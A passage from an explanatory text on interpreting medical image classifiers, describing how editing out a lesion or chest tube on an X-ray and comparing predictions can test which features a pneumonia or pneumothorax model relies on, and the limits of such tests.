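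This test gives a clear answer to a specific question without needing a saliency map. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the task and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which they find can outperform many complex attribution methods.

To test whether a network uses a lesion, one could replace the lesion with healthy-looking tissue and, separately, do the same to an area of equal size elsewhere in the lung. If the predicted probability of pneumonia falls from 0.90 to 0.30 after the first edit but only to 0.88 after the second, the lesion pixels matter to this prediction. The second edit helps rule out that any alteration would have had the same effect. Adding a lesion to a healthy X-ray would be a further check.

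Removing a lesion realistically is harder than pasting in a tag, and the network may react to traces of the editing. The result also describes only the model, which can respond strongly to a mark on an X-ray that has nothing to do with the disease. Sarpong and Commey warn against confusing an attribution score with a causal effect, which can't be established without further assumptions about how the data came about.

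Testing one feature at a time can also miss something the network uses. Suppose a network reports pneumothorax if it detects either a collapsed lung or a chest tube, and the X-ray shows both. Removing only one of them doesn't change the output, because the other is still there. The output changes only when both are removed. If the image is divided into 196 patches, there are 19,110 pairs to test, and far more groups of three or more. A saliency map can help choose which groups to test first, as can a radiologist who knows that patients with a pneumothorax often have chest tubes.
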